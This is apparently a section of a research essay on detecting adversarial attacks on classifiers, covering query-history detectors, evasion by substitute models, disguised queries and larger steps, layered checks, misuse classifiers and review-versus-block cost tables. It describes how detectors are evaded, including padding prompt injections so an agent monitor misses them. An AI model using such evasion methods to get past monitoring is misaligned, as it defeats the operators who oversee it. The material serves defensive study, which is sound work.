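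Even that may be optimistic, since attacks can transfer between models. An attacker can train a substitute model, attack it in private and submit only the finished image. *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Carlini and Wagner, 2019) calls this method surprisingly effective, although it doesn't always work. *Blacklight* (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2020) describes its success rates as low compared with those of attacks that query the target directly. Images that succeed have fooled both the substitute and the operator's model, so a third model may well get them wrong too.

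### The history of queries

An attacker who can't see inside a model can still search for an adversarial example by submitting an image, reading the answer, changing the image slightly and trying again. This often takes thousands of queries, most of them nearly identical. Stateful detection stores past queries and looks for such sequences, so it can distinguish two identical images by the queries that came before them. Difficulty signals can't do this because they use only the current input.

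Chen, Carlini and Wagner keep a separate history of queries for each user. They train a network to summarise an image as 256 numbers, so that similar pictures get similar summaries. Their detector measures the average distance from each new query to the 50 most similar earlier ones, and flags the query if that average falls below a threshold. They set the threshold so that the detector would flag 0.1% of the CIFAR-10 training images if those arrived in random order.

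In tests, the boundary attack and NES saw only the predicted label. The boundary attack, which moves along the decision boundary towards the original image, needed 14,720 queries on average and set off 288 alarms. NES, which uses random changes to estimate which direction to move in, needed 325,200 queries and set off 6,377 alarms. Both set off about one alarm per 51 queries, almost the highest rate possible for a detector that needs 50 earlier queries and clears the history after each alarm. Both attacks always succeeded eventually, but if the operator closes an account at each alarm, the attacker needs hundreds of accounts for the boundary attack and thousands for NES.

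The attacker can also disguise the queries by changing their brightness, rotating them or cropping them. Every tested version of NES that did this still set off at least 100 alarms on average.

Blacklight compares each query with earlier queries from all users, so changing accounts doesn't help an attacker. It rounds the pixel values, slides a window across the image and converts the contents of each window into a hash, a code that can't practically be reversed. It keeps 50 hashes per image and flags a query if more than 25 of them match those of an earlier query. The hashes depend on a secret value, so an attacker can't calculate them in advance.

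The table compares the two detectors on CIFAR-10. The last two columns give the share of attacks that succeeded within 100,000 queries when the operator rejected flagged queries but the attacker kept going.

| Attack | Queries flagged, per-user history | Queries flagged, Blacklight | Queries before first alarm, per-user history | Queries before first alarm, Blacklight | Success, per-user history | Success, Blacklight |
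|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NES, sees probabilities | 1.8% | 98.4% | 52 | 2 | 97% | 0% |
| NES, sees labels | 1.3% | 98.4% | 52 | 2 | 85% | 0% |
| Boundary | 1.0% | 68.8% | 54 | 28 | 82% | 0% |
| ECO | 1.8% | 99.6% | 53 | 2 | 78% | 0% |
| HopSkipJump | 1.7% | 96.4% | 52 | 6 | 100% | 0% |

Blacklight flagged fewer than 0.1% of ordinary test images, so for most of these attacks its likelihood ratio is close to 1,000 or higher. That figure depends on honest queries being dissimilar, as images in a benchmark usually are. *Query Provenance Analysis* notes that honest queries can be unexpectedly similar, which causes false alarms when a detector compares queries one pair at a time. A bank customer whose cheque is hard to read will probably photograph it several times, so the error flag and the history flag would both fire on an honest person.

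Attackers can also take larger steps between queries. Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, prove a limit for detectors that flag a query whose features are within a fixed distance of an earlier one's. Let δ be the attacker's random change and M the average distance between two honest images. Let K_U and K_L be the largest and smallest factors by which the feature extractor stretches distances. Then

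TPR ≤ P( ‖δ‖ ≤ (K_U / K_L) · M / (1 − FPR) )

A low false-positive rate requires a small threshold, which misses large changes. The bound is loose, because raising the false-positive rate from 0.1% to 1% increases the distance on its right-hand side by less than 1%, so the experiments are more informative. Hooda and colleagues tested Blacklight and a similar detector, PIHA, on two collections of a million images each. Catching more attack queries always meant flagging more honest ones, and larger changes made this trade-off worse. On ImageNet, both detectors did badly once the standard deviation of the changes exceeded 0.01.

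### Layers of detection

A second check can remove some of the false alarms. Lee, Fang and Chang (2026), in *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality*, first use a loose threshold, which is harder to evade, to find groups of similar queries, then check how the model's probabilities change from one query to the next. An attacker chooses each query in response to earlier answers, so the probabilities should be correlated over time. A surveillance camera also sends many similar frames, but nobody chooses them in response to the model's answers.

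In tests with four standard attacks, Lee and colleagues' system detected every attack sequence and had a false-positive rate of at most 6%. Another recent detector caught 97% but had a false-positive rate of 42%. The likelihood ratio for a flag was therefore about 17, compared with 2.3 for the other detector. This is a large improvement, but if 1 in 10,000 sequences contained an attack, a flagged sequence would still have only about a 0.2% chance of containing one. Lee and colleagues also expect the probabilities for honest video frames to be independent over time, which seems doubtful when a camera follows an approaching car, because the model may become steadily more confident.

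An account's query history can include how difficult its inputs were. Lee and colleagues describe an earlier defence that flags accounts with many queries whose top two probabilities are nearly equal, since attackers often search near the decision boundary. Hundreds of these near-ties from one account are much stronger evidence of an attack than a single scrawled 7. But a customer with bad handwriting could also produce many near-ties, and an attacker could spread the queries over several accounts.

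Query histories don't reveal every attack. If an attacker prepares an attack on a substitute model, the operator sees only the last step. A fraudster who writes fifty different sevens by hand may not trigger a similarity test either. But if the fraudster finds one that works and keeps resubmitting it, the repetition is easy to detect, even if the difficulty signal misses every copy.

### The sender and the content

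The sender's record can change the odds of an attack before the model examines the input. Suppose 1 in 100 inputs from newly opened accounts is an attack. If an error flag has a likelihood ratio of 30, and that ratio is the same for those accounts, a flagged input from one of them has a 23% chance of being an attack.

Records are useful partly because they are hard for attackers to rewrite. *Account-History Features for Social Bot Detection* (2026) compares detectors of automated social-media accounts. Detectors that used only an account's history did about as well as those that also used its posts, with no statistically significant difference. They did equally well after the experimenters rewrote the bots' posts to match the surface statistics of human writing.

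Abbasi and colleagues found that some of their detectors relied heavily on the length of the text that tools returned, which an attacker can control. When they added 1,200 characters to each injected text, the true-positive rate of the detector with tool counts fell from 77.1% to 3.3%. They didn't test whether the longer injections would still hijack the agent.

Evidence from different periods may be less redundant than several scores for the same input. *Identifying Security Platform Product Abuse with Machine Learning* (2026) combines data streams that cover different time scales and update at different rates, and this identified abuse far better than fixed rules did. In Claude Code's auto mode, a slower second check cleared about 95% of the false alarms from a quick first check.

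For language models, an operator can also use a classifier that looks for harmful content instead of difficulty. It should flag an easy question about building a weapon but not a hard one about geometry. *GAVEL* (2026) describes a detector that uses a language model's activations, and tests it on several categories of misuse. Each category was paired with harmless conversations that resembled it, which made the tests harder than ones with random prompts. The detector caught 97% of phishing conversations and flagged none of the harmless counterparts. For racism, it caught 100% but also flagged 9% of the counterparts.

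General language models may detect misuse better than specialised filters. *The bitter lesson of misuse detection* (2025) compared the two, and GPT-4 had the best overall score, 0.926. Many of the specialised systems missed even openly harmful requests, and some caught none in categories such as hacking. The general models did well on jailbreaks written as stories but poorly on those the paper calls generative.

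A content classifier doesn't help with the altered 7, because a picture of a digit is harmless in itself. The classifier and a difficulty signal can also raise false alarms on the same input. For example, a toxicologist's question might be hard for the model, and the classifier might also flag it as dangerous.

### Review or block?

The evidence needed depends on the response. For a choice between answering and handing the input to a person who will get it right, the earlier rule for abstaining is enough. It is known as Chow's rule, and it tells the system to hand over when

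P(error | x) > a / c

where c is the cost of a wrong answer and a the cost of handing over. If a wrong answer costs $100 and a review costs $2, the system should hand over any input with more than a 2% chance of error. With calibrated probabilities, that means any input whose top probability is below 98%.

If the reviewer also errs with probability e, the threshold rises to a/c + e. The model has about a 50% chance of misreading the scrawl, but a reviewer who sees only the scrawl may do no better. In that case, the bank should ask the customer what the digit is.

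Chow's rule supports the view that only the error matters when the choice is between answering and reviewing. Blocking the sender is a different choice. Suppose, using invented figures, that an attacker the bank doesn't block will cause another $1,000 of losses later, and that blocking an honest customer costs $500.

| | Honest, read correctly | Honest, misread | Attack, misread |
|---|---|---|---|
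| Accept the reading | $0 | $100 | $1,100 |
| Review it | $2 | $2 | $1,002 |
| Block the sender | $500 | $500 | $0 |

Suppose also that the model gets half of the flagged honest inputs wrong. The next table gives the expected cost of each response at each attack probability calculated earlier.

| Evidence | Chance of attack | Accept | Review | Block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error flag only | 0.3% | $53 | $5 | $499 |
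| Error and sender flags, overlapping | 2.6% | $77 | $28 | $487 |
| Error and sender flags, independent | 47% | $544 | $472 | $265 |

When an error flag is the only one raised, review is by far the cheapest response. Blocking becomes cheaper than review only when the chance of an attack exceeds about 33%. A bank that wrongly assumed independence would block a sender when the true chance of an attack was 2.6%, at an expected cost of $487 instead of $28 for review.

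Even at 47%, slightly more than half of the people the bank blocks are honest. If losing an honest customer cost $2,000, the threshold would rise to 67%, and the bank should review these inputs too.

One response between review and blocking is to reject flagged queries but leave the accounts open, as Li, Shan and colleagues do. They argue that banning makes false alarms more harmful and that attackers can open new accounts. Rejection works only if the detector flags most of an attack's queries, as Blacklight does. Rejection would do little with the per-user history, which left about 98% of an attack's queries unflagged.

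### How to test for errors and attacks separately

A test has to show whether a signal detects errors, attacks or both. It needs a separate set of inputs for each task, because an error detector and an attack detector should flag different inputs.

| Inputs | Should an error detector flag them? | Should an attack detector flag them? |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, model right | No | No |
| Ambiguous | Yes, unless any defensible label will do | No |
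| Rare but clear | Only if the model errs | No |
| Naturally misclassified | Yes | No |
| Attacked, model wrong | Yes | Yes |
| Attacked, model right | No | Yes, but count them separately |

A rare input may also be misclassified without an attack, so the tester has to record both the kind of each input and the model's answer. The tester also has to collect the misclassified inputs again for each model.

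The four kinds of test image that Weiss and colleagues used come fairly close to this design, but an attack detector also needs a direct comparison between attacks and natural errors. Weiss and colleagues warn against using a difficulty signal to choose the ambiguous images, because this can make the set unusually easy for similar signals and unusually hard for different ones. The images in an earlier ambiguous version of MNIST were chosen this way.

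People should check the labels, especially where a detector seems to have raised a false alarm. Arp and colleagues recommend inspecting false positives or a random sample by hand. They say testers must not simply delete inputs with uncertain labels, because the remaining test data would no longer represent real traffic. All 30 security papers they reviewed contained at least three of the ten mistakes on their list.

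Testers should set thresholds on realistic traffic, without using the test data. A stream of CIFAR-10 photographs in random order, for example, is a poor stand-in for a camera that sends 20 similar frames a second. Changes in the traffic can also make an old threshold useless. When Abbasi and colleagues hid the names of all the tools, the false-positive rate of the detector that used tool counts rose from 19.2% to 65.7% at the same threshold.

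The results should include precision at several stated base rates and the mix of honest inputs used for each figure. Failed attacks should have their own row, because how the tester counts them can change the result. The same detector had an AUROC of 0.47 on AgentDojo, where the tools and tasks were new to it. When Abbasi and colleagues added 4,987 failed attacks as negatives, the AUROC rose to 0.63, although the detector was no better at separating successful attacks from honest sessions.

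A test of combined signals should also measure how often each flag fires on honest inputs that already have the other. In the example with overlapping flags, the sender flag fires on 0.3% of all honest inputs but on 10% of those with an error flag.
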